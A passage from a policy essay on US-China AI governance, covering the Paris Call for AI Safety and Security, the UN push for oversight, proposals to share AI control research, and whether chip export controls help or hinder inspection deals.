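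Wider declarations commit the countries that matter most to even less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories support outside testing "where appropriate" and want to share warnings of serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Xi has also urged the UN to take a leading role. With Trump opposed, Guterres's request is unlikely to lead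 to binding rules for American developers soon.

Some useful steps don't require an agreement. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their research on keeping AI under control, and thinks the United States might gain by publishing even if China didn't. Chinese developers could use the research to make their open-weight models, which Americans also download, safer. Governments and companies would have to withhold any research that also made models more capable, which might be much of it.

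### Whether export controls help

Amodei wants to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls", as he put it in November. Chip controls give the United States more room to slow down because they keep Chinese developers short of compute. They also limit the number of places that can train a frontier model, which makes inspection easier.

The strongest complaint against the American controls is that they push China to become self-sufficient. Amir points out that within a year of the controls tightening, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing advanced chips for a Huawei phone. In his view, capability "migrated rather than disappeared". That is only partly true so far, since making a batch of phone chips is much easier than equipping a frontier data centre. But foreign suppliers have no record of the chips China makes at home, and smuggling leaves similar gaps. The controls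 therefore lengthen the American lead while gradually making the records that an inspector would want to start from less reliable.

They also reinforce the Chinese suspicion that pacing is a form of containment. That suspicion also exists outside China, where The Decoder described an earlier essay by Amodei as "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

The events of November are a small test of whether controls prevent agreement. The Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, unless the company is American. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs could strain the improving relations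 between the two countries. But Xi called at the meeting for more coordination against AI's safety risks, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported, and the two sides promised to cooperate more. So the controls haven't stopped China from accepting agreements that require it to give up almost nothing, but nobody has yet asked it to accept one that would require it to give up a lot.

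China would probably want chips in return for accepting inspections. American negotiators have kept chips out of the talks, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that export controls were not part of the AI discussions. This protects the controls from a president who wants a deal, but it also leaves the United States with little to offer in return.

Trading chips for inspections would be risky, because China could take the chips and then expel the inspectors. The United States could reduce the risk by selling in small batches to data centres that both sides monitor, or by renting out computing power abroad, which it could switch off if China broke the agreement. Rented computing in Malaysia is much easier to monitor than a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, so the November rule may have blocked one of the better ways to start such a trade.

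Trump seems willing to loosen the chip export controls eventually anyway. He told Fox News that once newer chips have overtaken Nvidia's Blackwell line, perhaps in two or three years, the United States might let China buy it, and he did not mention asking for anything in return.
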